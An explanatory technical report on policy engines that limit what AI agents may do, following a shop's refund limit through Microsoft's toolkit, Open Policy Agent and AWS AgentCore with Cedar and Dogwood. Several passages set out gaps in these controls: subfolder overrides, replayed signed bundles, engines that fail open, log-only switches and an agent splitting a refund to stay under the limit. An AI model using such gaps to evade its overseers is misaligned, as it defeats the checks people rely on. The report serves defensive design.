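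The YAML format can't express the rule. Its `in` operator checks one value against a fixed list in the policy file, and no operator compares two values from the context. The host would have to do the comparison and send the result as a true-or-false field, perhaps `items_match_order`. A reviewer of the policy file would then see the field's name but not the logic behind it. One advantage of the same restriction is that a YAML rule can't read the refund limit from separate data, so anyone who reviews the file also reviews the limit.

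A Rego rule also depends on which engine evaluates it. In local mode, if Open Policy Agent isn't installed, the toolkit uses a small built-in parser, which Microsoft recommends for development and testing. The parser handles equality, inequality and a few other simple patterns. Microsoft's list of supported patterns doesn't include "less than", sets built in this way or the `count` function, so even the basic refund limit needs the full engine. The decision object gives the engine's name as "opa" in both cases, which makes it harder to notice that a test used the built-in parser.

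### Mixing formats

The evaluator checks Rego and Cedar only when no YAML rule matches, so a YAML rule that allows a refund overrides a Cedar rule that forbids it. When no YAML rule matches, the evaluator runs the other engines in the order they were registered and uses the first answer returned without an error. A Rego policy that begins with `default allow = false` returns an answer for every request, so the evaluator runs a Cedar engine registered after it only if Rego fails.

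Microsoft's tutorial presents this arrangement as defence in depth. In its example, YAML rules handle quick checks, a Rego policy lets administrators do anything, and a Cedar policy forbids writing to restricted data. But when an administrator's agent tries to write to restricted data, the Rego policy allows the call and the evaluator never checks the Cedar policy. To let every layer block a call, a developer needs a different component, which the specification calls a composite interceptor and which blocks a call as soon as one of its members denies it.

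The evaluation order also undermines one of Microsoft's suggestions for moving from YAML to Rego, which is to run both and compare their decisions in the audit log. The evaluator stops when a YAML rule matches, so the log has only one decision for that call. The tutorial's test function avoids this by running the same sample calls through two separate evaluators. It reports any differences or, if there are none, that the YAML rules are safe to remove. This check is much weaker than Margrave's, which covered every combination of values. If the two policies treat a refund with no amount differently, the function can't detect it unless the samples include such a refund.

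### Who can read and change the rules

Individual YAML rules are easy to read, even for security or operations staff who don't program, but what a rule does depends on the others. Microsoft's sample production policy, `strict.yaml`, has a default of `deny` and rules against running code and shell commands. Its last rule, however, matches every call that names a tool and applies the action `audit`, which permits the call and logs it. The evaluator stops at the first match, so this rule permits every tool that the earlier rules haven't refused, although someone who checked only the default would expect those tools to be denied.

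Rego can mislead readers too. One of the tutorial's Rego rules is described in a comment as blocking file deletion unconditionally, but it allows every tool except file deletion, and another rule in the same policy lets administrators delete files. Cedar is easier to review in one respect, because a `forbid` rule blocks whatever it matches regardless of the other rules, provided the data it needs is present. These individual examples don't establish how often people misread each format, but they suggest that a shop should give reviewers sample refunds with the expected answers as well as the text of a rule.

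YAML policies can have different layouts. Strands Agents, another agent framework, documents an integration with the toolkit in which each rule has an effect, such as `allow`, and a list of the actions it covers. Rules in Microsoft's own format have a condition and an action instead, so a team switching between the two formats would have to rewrite its policy files.

The toolkit includes a linter, a program that checks policy files for common mistakes. According to *feat: add governance policy linter CLI command*, the proposed code change that introduced it, the linter catches invalid YAML, missing or outdated fields, unknown operators and actions, and conflicting rules. It cannot detect a valid but incorrect value, such as 7500 entered instead of 750. For Cedar, a developer can supply a schema, which describes the valid actions and data types, to catch errors before a rule goes live. Microsoft's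 *Releases* also lists a tool from June 2026 that replays tests to check whether a policy still behaves as expected after a change.

How soon an edit takes effect depends on the engine. If the rules are on an Open Policy Agent server, the toolkit queries it for every call, so new rules apply as soon as they are loaded there. In command-line mode, the toolkit starts Open Policy Agent for each call and gives it the path to the policy file. A saved edit should therefore apply to the next call, and anyone who can write to the file can change a running agent's limits without review. In the tutorials, the host loads YAML files when it starts. Loading more files later adds their rules to the existing ones, so the old permission for refunds under $500 would remain alongside a new limit of $100. To replace rules on a running system, a host would have to build a new evaluator from the edited files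 and switch to it.

The toolkit can also collect policy files from the folder an agent is working in and from the folders above it. Under the draft specification, a rule in a subfolder can't replace a parent folder's `deny` rule of the same name. But the subfolder can add an `allow` rule with a different name and a higher priority, or declare `inherit: false`, which drops all the parent policies. Anyone who can edit a project's files may therefore be able to bypass company-wide rules. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment on a technology firm's website, predicts that most teams will find ownership of the YAML files a bigger problem than the enforcement engine.

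### Microsoft's speed and coverage figures

Microsoft claims in the release announcement that the toolkit adds less than 0.1 milliseconds to an action in 99% of cases. In its *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026), the policy check alone meets that claim, at 0.03 milliseconds. The time rose to 0.42 milliseconds when Microsoft added checks of the agent's trust score and privilege level and a tamper-evident audit log. The benchmark used YAML and JSON rules inside one process on one computer, with no network traffic. Microsoft estimates that starting Open Policy Agent for every call takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, though a model call typically takes longer.

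Microsoft also claims that the toolkit is the first to address all ten risks to agent applications listed by OWASP, a software security non-profit. Microsoft itself matched a feature to each risk, which doesn't show how well any of the features works.

### The Agent Control Specification

A Rego or Cedar policy can determine whether a refund is allowed, but someone still has to decide when to evaluate the policy and what information to send it. On 2 June 2026 Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which standardises those decisions. The company is building it into the toolkit as the policy layer of version 5.

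The developer makes these choices in a *manifest*, a YAML file that contains no refund limit. This one adapts an email example from Microsoft:

```yaml
agent_control_specification_version: "0.3.1-beta"
metadata: {name: refund-agent}
policies:
  refund_policy:
    type: rego
    bundle: ./policy
    query: data.refunds.verdict
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"
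    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"
    policy: {id: refund_policy}
tools:
  issue_refund: {type: Tool, id: issue_refund, clearance: internal}
```

The `policies` block specifies the rules' language, their folder and the value to query. The next block configures the host to run that policy immediately before each tool call and check the call's arguments, which include the refund amount. The last block gives the refund tool a security label that the rules can read.

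A manifest can place checks at eight points: when the agent starts and shuts down, when input arrives, before and after a model call, before and after a tool call, and before the final output. Each point has only one policy, so there is no need to decide whether YAML, Rego or Cedar goes first.

At each check, the host supplies a *snapshot* of everything the policy may need. It can add evidence from classifiers or from language models acting as judges. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* lets the policy return *allow*, *warn*, *deny*, *escalate* or *transform*. *Transform* replaces the value under review, for instance with a version without private details. *Escalate* sends the call for approval, and the host must block the call if it has no approval system. A rule could therefore send only refunds of $500 or more to a manager. The older YAML format has no *escalate* action, and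 the specification's separate approval setting covers all tool calls.

Any failure in ACS itself produces a *deny*, which resolves the contradiction in the older draft. The denial carries a reason code that policies are not allowed to use, so operators can tell an ACS failure from a policy denial, such as one for a refund over the limit.

ACS leaves the decision logic to the rule language, so the Rego author has to set the limit, combine permissions with prohibitions and handle missing amounts. ACS stores nothing between checks, so a cap on a customer's total refunds works only if the host includes earlier refunds in the snapshot. Microsoft calls the system deterministic because the same manifest, snapshot and evidence always give the same answer. But if a language model supplies part of the evidence, that part may differ between runs.

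By default, the logs leave out tool arguments to protect private data. If someone raised the limit by mistake, the shop could find the relevant decisions in these logs but would have to get the refund amounts from its payment records.

Microsoft's *agt-policies* describes an early version of the new Python package, which also closes some gaps in the folder system. A subfolder's permission can no longer override a parent folder's refusal of the same calls. While the agent runs, the package keeps the active Rego rules outside the agent's workspace, so a coding agent that edits the policy file in its own project doesn't change them. An authorised edit to that file presumably also has no effect until the host prepares the rules again.

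The shop can now, for example, let operations staff edit the refund limit in the Rego file while the security team controls the manifest. Changes to the manifest need at least as much review as changes to the Rego file, because someone who can edit only the manifest can still remove the limit by pointing `bundle` to a different folder of rules.

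## Open Policy Agent and rules kept in a repository

A rule kept in a repository can take effect before the agent's next release. Open Policy Agent can download new rules from a server and apply them without a restart. The shop can therefore review and test a change to its refund limit and still have it in force minutes after approval.

### The check before a tool call

Suppose the shop built its customer-service agent with AI SDK, and an Open Policy Agent server runs on the same machine. In the set-up that AI SDK documents, two lines of the agent's code connect them:

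```ts
const client = httpPolicyClient({ url: 'http://localhost:8181' });
const toolApproval = opaPolicy({ client, path: 'agent/call/decision' });
```

The first line gives the server's address, and the second names the value to ask for. Once the developer passes `toolApproval` to the function that runs the agent, the software queries the server before each tool call that the model makes. The refund limit isn't in this code. It is in a Rego file that the server has loaded:

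```rego
package agent.call

default decision := {"decision": "deny"}

decision := {"decision": "allow"} if {
    input.tool.name == "issue_refund"
    input.args.amount < 500
}
```

When the server loads a version with 750 in the last condition, the next query gets an answer under the new limit, with no change to the agent's program. (The `default` line refuses every other tool as well, so a real file would need rules for those.)

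AI SDK can also apply a policy before the model receives its tools. A second rule returns a list of permitted tools, and the SDK hides the others from the model. During a fraud alert, the shop could take the refund tool off this list, which should make the agent less likely to promise refunds that the engine would then block. If the engine returns an error or a malformed list, the model gets no tools.

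### From pull request to bundle

To raise the limit, an employee opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge an edit into the version that the shop uses. A colleague reviews it while an automated pipeline runs the tests. As Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* explains, a test is an ordinary Rego rule whose name begins with `test_`. These two cover the new limit:

```rego
package agent.call_test

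import data.agent.call

test_749_allowed if {
    call.decision.decision == "allow" with input as {
        "tool": {"name": "issue_refund"}, "args": {"amount": 749}}
}

test_750_denied if {
    call.decision.decision == "deny" with input as {
        "tool": {"name": "issue_refund"}, "args": {"amount": 750}}
}
```

The words `with input as` substitute a made-up tool call for a real one. The first test fails under the old rule and passes after the edit. If the employee types 7500 in the rule, the second test fails. But the same person often writes the rule and its tests, and any misunderstanding of what the business wanted will then be in both.

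`opa test` skips any test whose `test_` prefix is misspelled, and a run with no tests still succeeds unless the pipeline uses the `--fail-on-empty` option. A coverage report lists the lines of the policy that no test evaluated. It can point a reviewer to an untested exception, but it can't show whether a number in the policy is wrong.

After the colleague approves the change and someone merges it, the pipeline builds a *bundle*, which Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes as a compressed archive of Rego files, data files and an optional manifest. The manifest has a field for the revision. In the documentation's example, the revision is a Git commit hash, the identifier that the version-control system Git calculates for each saved change. The shop should also use the commit hash, because the engine copies the revision into its decision log.

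The pipeline can then sign the bundle by computing a hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each file and signing the list of hashes with a private key. Administrators give each engine the matching public key separately. When a bundle arrives, the engine verifies the signature, checks that the list covers exactly the files in the archive, and recomputes each hash. If someone changed the limit in one of those files after signing, that file's hash will not match the one in the list.

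Signing only helps if administrators configure the engines to require it, since an engine without that setting activates unsigned bundles. A bundle also carries only one signature, so the standard check can't require both an editor and a reviewer to sign.

The check also ignores when a bundle was signed. This makes rollback simple, because the shop can republish last week's bundle and the engines will accept it. But anyone who can write to the bundle server could also republish an old bundle, with its valid signature, and restore the $750 limit after the shop had cut it to $100.

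Publishing a bundle means uploading it to a web server or cloud storage. The documentation gives sample permissions for Amazon's storage service that allow uploads and downloads, but notes that engines in production only need to download. If the shop gave every engine the sample permissions, an attacker who broke into one engine's machine could replace the bundle for all of them. Signature checks would block a forged bundle, but the attacker could still substitute an older one whose signature is valid.

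### How long two limits overlap

By default, each Open Policy Agent engine checks the server for a new bundle every 60 to 120 seconds. An engine that checks just before the shop publishes the new limit may keep applying the old one after other engines have switched. This can last up to about two minutes, plus the time it takes to download and activate the bundle.

Most engines update sooner. The settings give only the minimum and maximum wait between polls, so this estimate assumes that engines poll independently and that every wait between 60 and 120 seconds is equally likely. The average wait is then 90 seconds, and the probability that a given engine still has the old bundle *t* seconds after publication is 1 − *t*/90 in the first minute and (120 − *t*)²/10,800 in the second.

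| Seconds after publication | Chance that a given engine has the old limit | Expected number out of ten engines |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67% | 6.7 |
| 60 | 33% | 3.3 |
| 90 | 8% | 0.8 |
| 120 | 0% | 0 |

An engine takes 47 seconds on average to get the new limit, but with ten engines, there is a 58% chance that at least one still has the old limit after 90 seconds.

During the overlap, a customer whose $620 refund was refused may succeed on a second attempt because the request reaches a different engine. After an emergency cut in the refund limit to $100, some agents can keep paying refunds of up to $499.99 for two more minutes.

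The shop can shorten the overlap. One example in the documentation polls every 10 to 20 seconds, which cuts the maximum overlap to 20 seconds but sends about six times as many requests. With *long polling*, the server holds each request open until it has a new bundle or a time limit expires, so updates arrive almost immediately. Faster updates also spread a bad bundle faster, unless the shop serves each new bundle to only a few engines first.

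In an emergency, waiting for someone to approve the pull request usually takes longer than the two minutes. If the fraud alert comes at three in the morning, somebody has to wake a colleague to approve the change.

### Invalid bundles and unreachable servers

If a new bundle fails the signature check or doesn't compile, the engine keeps running the old one and reports the failure. This protects the shop from a broken file, but it is dangerous during the emergency cut because the engines can still allow refunds of $499 after the pull request is merged and the pipeline has finished.

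The failure does appear in the reports that Open Policy Agent's *Status* describes. When an engine downloads and activates a bundle, or fails to, it can send a central server the revision it is running, the time of its last successful activation and any errors. The shop has to set up a service to receive these reports, and should treat a change as finished only when every engine has reported the new revision, not when the upload succeeds.

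An engine that can't reach the bundle server keeps using the rules it already has. The bundle settings include no maximum age, so a disconnected engine could apply last month's limit indefinitely.

A restart during such an outage is riskier because the engine starts without any rules unless the shop has turned on persistence. With persistence on, the engine tries to load its last activated bundle from disk.

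An engine without rules would probably return an empty result rather than an error. AI SDK would then treat the call as one that no rule matches and allow it, whatever the amount. The policy's `default` line wouldn't prevent this, because it is part of the missing bundle.

The shop can prevent this by sending no requests to an engine until a health check confirms that its bundle is active. AI SDK also offers a wrapper that can refuse any call the policy doesn't match. The wrapper is meant mainly for tools that an agent discovers while running.

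### Tracing one disputed refund

Suppose the shop raises the limit to $750 on 1 October. On 6 October the agent refunds $620 for a dishwasher, and a finance manager who believes the limit is still $500 objects. An investigator searches the decision log for the order number and finds this entry, invented and shortened here:

```json
{
  "decision_id": "b81f-2207",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-06T09:41:12Z",
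  "bundles": {"refunds": {"revision": "3f9c2ab"}},
  "path": "agent/call/decision",
  "input": {
    "tool": {"name": "issue_refund"},
    "args": {"order": "A-1009", "amount": 620}
  },
  "result": {"decision": "allow"}
}
```

The revision is the commit hash from the manifest. The investigator looks it up in the repository and finds the edit from 500 to 750, with its author and date. An ordinary Git commit doesn't record who approved it. The hosting service stores approvals with the pull request, so the investigator opens that next. In it, an operations analyst had explained that too many ordinary refunds were waiting for staff, and a payments engineer had approved the change. The agent followed the rule in force, and the remaining problem is that nobody told the finance team.

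If several rules could have allowed the refund, the log entry can also show which one did. When the author has attached an identifier to each rule, Open Policy Agent lists the identifiers of the rules that succeeded. When logging is on, the server also returns the decision number with its answer. If the shop stores that number with the payment, an investigator doesn't have to match the payment to its log entry by order and time. Very recent refunds may be missing from the central log because each engine uploads its entries only every five to ten minutes by default.

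### Where the trail breaks

The trail would have been much less useful if the limit had been stored as data. Suppose the rule compares the amount with `data.refund_limit`, and operations staff change that number through the engine's API. Open Policy Agent normally blocks API changes to data from a bundle, but a bundle can cover only part of the data and leave the rest editable. If the limit were in the editable part, the log entries before and after the change would have the same revision, and the commit wouldn't contain the limit. Tests that substitute a fixed limit for the live one wouldn't catch a wrong value either.

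To avoid resending a whole bundle after a small change, a server can send a *delta bundle*, which contains only changes to data. The shop can't sign a delta bundle. The engine also doesn't save it to disk, so an engine that restarts while the server is down may return to an older limit. A delta bundle with an empty list of changes deletes all the data, including the limit. The missing limit has the same effect on a rule as the renamed `amount` field described earlier.

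Including the current limit in the reason the rule returns would partly solve this, because the log contains the rule's whole answer. The investigator would then know that the limit was 750, but would still need a separate change record to find out who set it.

The log may also be incomplete. AI SDK's default query includes the whole conversation with the customer, so the shop will probably want a *masking rule* that removes personal details before upload. The log entry then lists the removed fields. A *drop rule* keeps entire decisions out of the log. Both are written in Rego and can be in the same repository as the refund rule, so a single pull request could raise the refund limit and stop the engine from logging large refunds. Someone outside the refund team should review changes to the masking and drop rules. If the shop has capped logging, the engine also discards entries when traffic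 exceeds the cap, though its status reports count the discarded entries.

Open Policy Agent accepts any text as a bundle's revision, so an employee could build a bundle from uncommitted edits and label it with the hash of the last approved commit. An investigator who suspects this can rebuild the bundle from that commit and compare the files.

### Record-keeping under Article 12 of the EU AI Act

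Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify situations where a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and the organisation using the system.

The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk. That category mainly covers a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products already subject to safety rules. A bank whose agent assessed loan applicants would have more reason to worry about the classification.

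These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) covers the postponement.

A decision log could provide part of the required record, since it captures the calls an agent attempted and the engine's decision on each. It doesn't show whether an approved call succeeded or include calls that bypassed the engine. The Act also requires organisations to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, so a drop rule or a cap on logging could leave gaps in the records they must keep.

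The history of a rule fits better with the technical documentation that the Act requires from providers than with Article 12, which doesn't mention commits or reviewers. The documentation must describe relevant changes to the system over its life. An organisation with a high-risk agent would therefore benefit from keeping its logs, the rule history and the revision numbers that connect them.

### Errors that reviewers can miss

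A reviewer can approve a rule without understanding it, and even a complete audit trail won't show whether the reviewer worked through every condition or just clicked the button. This is a real risk with Rego, because a rule can look correct but have no effect.

*RegoMender* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. A rule is supposed to reject any new program missing any of the labels `app`, `env` and `owner`. It looks up the program's labels, subtracts them from the required set, and refuses the program if anything is left. But if the program has no `labels` field, the lookup has no value, the rule stops there, and the program can pass. The corrected rule substitutes an empty list when the field is missing.

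To build a collection of real Rego errors, the researchers searched the histories of 2,847 GitHub repositories with at least 40 commits between January 2020 and June 2024, and found 54,821 possible fixes. They kept only changes to a single Rego file and removed duplicates and unclear cases. They then ran the code from before and after each change through Open Policy Agent's own checks, and kept the change only if the earlier version failed and the developer's fix passed. This left 1,159 defects, which they sorted by the first error that appeared.

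| First error | Defects |
|---|---|
| The code doesn't parse, or uses outdated syntax | 348 |
| Wrong data types or function arguments | 209 |
| Valid code that fails a test | 196 |
| Undefined names or faulty imports | 162 |
| Variables assigned or scoped wrongly | 93 |
| Missing fields or unexpected input structure | 81 |
| Recursive rules, conflicting rules or faulty defaults | 70 |

In 698 of the cases, fixing the first error exposed another. Many of these defects would never reach a running engine, because code that doesn't parse can't be activated. The errors that matter most for the refund limit are valid rules that allow too much. The collection includes these only where a test exposed the problem, so the table can't be used to estimate how common they are.

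RegoMender is a repair system in which language-model agents analyse an error, edit the file and rerun the checks, and can undo edits that do not help. It produced valid code for 82.9% of the defects and passed the tests for 77.9%, which was 13.4% better than the strongest competing method. It also repaired 86.4% of 132 publicly catalogued security vulnerabilities.

These results are useful for getting a broken policy to work again. But a repair can pass the tests without doing what the business wanted, so a person would still have to read a repaired refund rule before the shop published it.

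### Policy-as-code in public projects

In *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects*, Foalem, Khomh and colleagues (2026) studied which public projects use these tools. In March 2025 they found 28 policy-as-code tools in the first 100 results of a Google search and kept nine that were open-source and mainly intended for writing policies. They then searched GitHub for files typical of each tool and found 5,942 repositories after removing duplicates. They kept only projects with at least five stars or five forks (signs that other developers had noticed the project) and a last commit in 2024. This left 399 projects, about three-quarters of which had fewer than ten contributors.

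Open Policy Agent was the most common tool, accounting for 62% of the policy files and appearing in 29% of the projects. Kyverno, a tool for Kubernetes whose rules are written in YAML, was second with 16% of the files and 21% of the projects. Cedar appeared in only 4% of the projects. Most projects used a single tool, and Open Policy Agent was the tool most often used alongside others.

Two researchers also sorted the projects by type, with substantial agreement. They classified 37% as documentation, 32% as tooling and 17% as infrastructure for building and running software. Projects for operating machine-learning systems made up 1%, and AI research projects only 0.2%, or about one repository. The researchers used a language model, with experts checking its work, to identify five broad purposes for the policies: security, compliance, cost control, workflow automation and control over deployments.

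Those figures describe public code from before most of the agent tools in this report existed. The sample ends more than a year before Microsoft released its toolkit, so it doesn't measure how many organisations now use Rego to control agents. The large share of documentation also suggests that many of the files are examples rather than rules in daily use. Even the other files may sit in a repository without an engine enforcing them.

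The policies of most interest here are the least likely to be public. A shop that published its refund limit would tell fraudsters how much they could claim without human review. Even a leaked policy file wouldn't show how long approvals take, how often staff skip them in an emergency, or whether anyone notices when an engine rejects a bundle. To find out, researchers would need access to companies' pull requests, status reports and decision logs.

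## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and Cedar rules edited through a cloud service

Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which AWS made generally available in March 2026, combines the repository and console approaches. Its rules are Cedar code, so a company can keep them in a repository and analyse them mathematically. But the policy engine runs as a cloud service, and anyone with the right permission can edit a rule in a web console so that the change takes effect within seconds.

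### A refund passes through the gateway

AgentCore hosts agents and connects them to tools through a gateway, which enforces the rules. The rules apply even before the model asks for a refund. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, when an agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway leaves off any that the current rules would always refuse. The refund tool stays on the list because the rules allow some refunds.

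Suppose the model then generates a call for the $620 dishwasher refund. The program running the agent sends the call to the gateway with a token that identifies the user. The engine takes the username from the token and the amount from the call's arguments. No rule permits a refund of $620, so the gateway returns a refusal without contacting the refund tool. It also records the decision in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service.

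The model can't alter the token, but it writes the tool call's arguments. One of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and it reads that date from the arguments. If the model supplied a date later than the real one, by mistake or because an attacker had manipulated it, the rule could allow a refund on an old order. A limit on the amount doesn't have this weakness, because the refund tool pays the same amount that the rule checks.

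### From an English sentence to a Cedar rule

An operations manager who doesn't know Cedar can describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it. One of AWS's examples is "Allow user refund-agent to process refunds when the amount is less than $500." The service produces a candidate rule much like this one, which has shortened names:

```cedar
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
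  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.amount < 500 &&
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent"
};
```

The tags hold facts from the user's token. The rule therefore applies only to calls that the account named `refund-agent` makes through this gateway.

The service then checks the candidate rule against a schema it generates from the gateway's tool descriptions. A rule that refers to `refund_amount` fails the check if the tool's argument is called `amount`.

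If the candidate passes, Cedar Analysis converts it into a logical formula and looks for rules that allow everything, refuse everything or contain an impossible condition. In one AWS example, a refund rule requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, when the author meant either. Another rule allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 100 units or fewer than 100, which covers every order. When a check fails, the model receives the error and tries again. AWS reports that this loop makes the translations significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

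The checks can't resolve an ambiguous sentence. AWS warns against conditions of the form "A or B and C". Suppose the manager asks for refunds "when the amount is under $500 or the item is faulty and the customer has a receipt". This can be read in two ways, both of which produce a valid Cedar rule: either every refund needs a receipt, or only refunds of $500 or more do.

Somebody therefore has to read the candidate before putting it into force, but the interface makes this step easy to skip. According to AWS's developer reference page *update_policy*, the new definition can be either Cedar text or the identifier of a generated rule, so an editor can install a generated rule without opening it.

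AWS also checks how rules interact when someone attaches them to a gateway. In its example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but together they block all refunds for Gold customers. If the check finds such a conflict, the operation fails and the editor receives a description of it.

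### What a solver can prove about the raise to $750

Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory between requests, so each rule corresponds to a logical formula of limited size. For the refund rule, let *N* be true when a request comes from `refund-agent`, asks for a refund and goes to the shop's gateway. Let *x* be the amount. The two versions of the rule are:

- Old: *N* and *x* < 500
- New: *N* and *x* < 750

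With several rules, the formula for the whole policy is true when at least one `permit` formula is true and no `forbid` formula is.

A *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, compares the versions by looking for a request that the new version allows and the old one refuses. For such a request, *N* must be true and *x* must be at least 500 and below 750. A refund of $620 meets these conditions, so the new version allows at least one request that the old one refuses.

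The solver then checks whether the old version allows any request that the new one doesn't. Such a request would need an amount below 500 and also at least 750, which is impossible, so the edit takes away no refund that the old rule allowed. This proof covers every possible amount, including untested ones. Margrave, the older comparison tool, needed someone to divide the amounts into bands first.

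The same pair of searches gives these results for other edits to the $500 rule:

| Edit | Newly allowed | Newly refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise to $750 | $620 | None | More permissive |
| Raise to $7,500 by mistake | $620 or $5,000 | None | More permissive |
| Raise to $750 and drop the username condition | A $50 refund by another agent | None | More permissive |
| Cut to $100 | None | $300 | Less permissive |
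| Raise to $750 but require a receipt | $620 with a receipt | $300 without one | Neither |

AWS's example comparison gives one status for each combination of user type, action and resource type. This is useful when an edit has the opposite effect from the one it seems to have. In the example, the status is "More permissive" even though the edit adds a condition and so looks like a restriction. The edit adds the condition to the rule's exception, which then covers fewer orders. The rule therefore allows more orders, including one for 73 limited-edition items that the old version refused.

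But the intended raise to the refund limit and both mistaken edits would get that same status. The shop could catch these mistakes by also comparing each new version with a fixed ceiling, a rule that lets `refund-agent` pay refunds under $1,000. This check would flag the $7,500 version and the version without a username condition, because both allow refunds that the ceiling doesn't. It would pass the correct edit, but it would also pass a limit of $950 typed by mistake.

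AWS provides the comparison in an open-source command-line tool, which the shop could run whenever someone proposes an edit. If the solver proves that the new version allows nothing the old one didn't, as it would for an emergency cut to $100, the edit could take effect at once. Any other edit, such as a raise, would wait for a second person's approval.

None of these proofs shows that the rule matches what its author meant. The `< 500` rule that wrongly refuses refunds of exactly $500 passes the schema check and contains no contradiction. The solver can report that it differs from a `<= 500` version at exactly $500, but only if somebody thinks of that version. The $1,000 ceiling has the same limitation, since a person has to choose it.

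### Who can change a rule, and who has to agree

AWS controls editing through Identity and Access Management (IAM), its general system for setting what users and programs may do in an account. An authorised person can type a description or edit Cedar code in the console, and a program can make the same change through the API.

This process doesn't include approval by a second person. The update request that AWS documents contains the engine and policy identifiers, a description, the new definition and a validation setting, but no approver. According to AWS's reference page on policy summaries, a policy can be active, in the middle of a change, or in one of three failed states, but there is no state for an edit awaiting approval.

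The automatic checks are the only built-in review, and the editor can bypass some of them. By default, the service rejects a rule if the analysis finds a problem. With the setting `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, it accepts any rule that passes the schema check. A shop may need this setting in an emergency. AWS recommends `forbid` rules for emergency shutdowns, but the analysis could reject a rule that forbids all refunds because it would leave the existing permission with no effect, much as in the Gold customer conflict. Staff should rehearse a shutdown to find this out before an emergency.

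A team that wants a second person to approve rule changes can deploy the rules from files. CloudFormation, AWS's system for creating cloud resources from templates, supports AgentCore policies and their validation setting. The team can keep the template in a repository, require a colleague to approve each pull request, and give only the pipeline that deploys the template permission to edit the rules. Rules generated from English can go through the same review once someone copies the Cedar text into the template.

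The approval requirement works only if nobody can bypass the pipeline. An employee with console access can still change the limit directly, and the template will still list the old number. A later deployment that changes the same rule will overwrite the console edit. The shop should therefore make the emergency cut by adding a separate `forbid` rule instead of editing the reviewed one.

Permission to change the gateway needs as much protection as permission to edit rules, because each gateway has a setting that determines whether it enforces its engine's decisions or only logs them. AWS lets customers switch this setting without interrupting the service, so someone who can't edit rules could still use it to stop their enforcement. According to Pulumi's *AgentcoreResourcePolicy* (2026), documentation for another deployment tool, customers can attach a policy to the gateway that limits which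 accounts, users or roles may manage it.

According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, new and changed rules apply within a few seconds. With Open Policy Agent's default download settings, changes can take up to two minutes to apply. The AWS service processes updates in the background, so the editor has to check an update's status to learn whether it succeeded.

CloudWatch holds the engine's decisions on refunds, but the record of who changed a policy is kept elsewhere. The policy's own entry gives the time of the last change and an optional description, where an editor could write a reason. To find out who made the change, AWS customers normally use CloudTrail, which logs management requests across an account. CloudTrail can identify the account or role behind an edit, but not the colleague who agreed to it. If the pipeline made the edit, the log identifies the pipeline, and an investigator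 then has to check the pull request.

To undo a change, a team has to enter the old rule again. AWS's *Manage Policies and Policy Engines* describes operations to list, read, update and delete, but none to restore an earlier version. A team that edits only in the console should therefore save a copy of each rule before changing it. If the team uses templates, the old text is already in its repository.

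### Testing a rule on live traffic

AgentCore can dry-run individual rules. The engine evaluates a rule in `LOG_ONLY` mode on every request and logs what the rule would have done, but only the active rules determine the outcome. This avoids the problem with AI SDK's dry run, which approves every call while it is on.

To test the raise, the shop could leave the $500 rule active and add a second rule in log-only mode that permits refunds under $750. A $620 refund would still fail, but the engine would count it as a *decision flip*, a request whose answer would change if the new rule were active. After a week, the shop would know how many refunds between $500 and $749.99 the agent had requested, and could review some before activating the rule.

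AWS treats a sustained count of zero for a new `forbid` rule as a sign that the rule won't block current traffic. The count covers only the traffic of that period, so a rule against large refunds might change no decisions in a quiet week and then block hundreds of large refunds after a product recall.

The engine also tests each log-only rule against the active rules but not against other log-only rules. Suppose the shop tries out a permission for refunds under $750 together with a ban on refunds for flagged accounts. For a $620 refund on a flagged account, the engine would report that the permission would flip the decision, even though the ban would override the permission if both were active.

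Log-only mode can also serve as a switch. The shop could write and review the emergency rule in advance, then leave it in log-only mode. When an alert comes in, an analyst would only have to make the rule active, and could switch it back afterward. But IAM permission to update a policy also allows changing its text, so to prevent the analyst from rewriting rules, the shop would have to build a small tool that only switches the mode.

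### Dogwood and limits over several calls

A Cedar rule evaluates one request at a time, so an agent can get around a $500 limit by splitting a $620 dishwasher refund into two payments of $310. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar for rules that depend on what an agent has already done. Every valid Cedar rule is also valid in Dogwood. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), the interpreter first evaluates the conditions about past actions, then passes the results as ordinary facts to Cedar, which makes the decision.

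This rule, adapted from a cap on bank transfers in AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, limits the refunds on one order to less than $500 in 24 hours:

```text
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (total: Long). (
    (sum x for (x: Long), (k: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 24h (
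        AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund"::request{
          input.order: context.input.order,
          input.amount: x
        } && tp(k)
      )
    )) == total && total >= 500
  )
};
```

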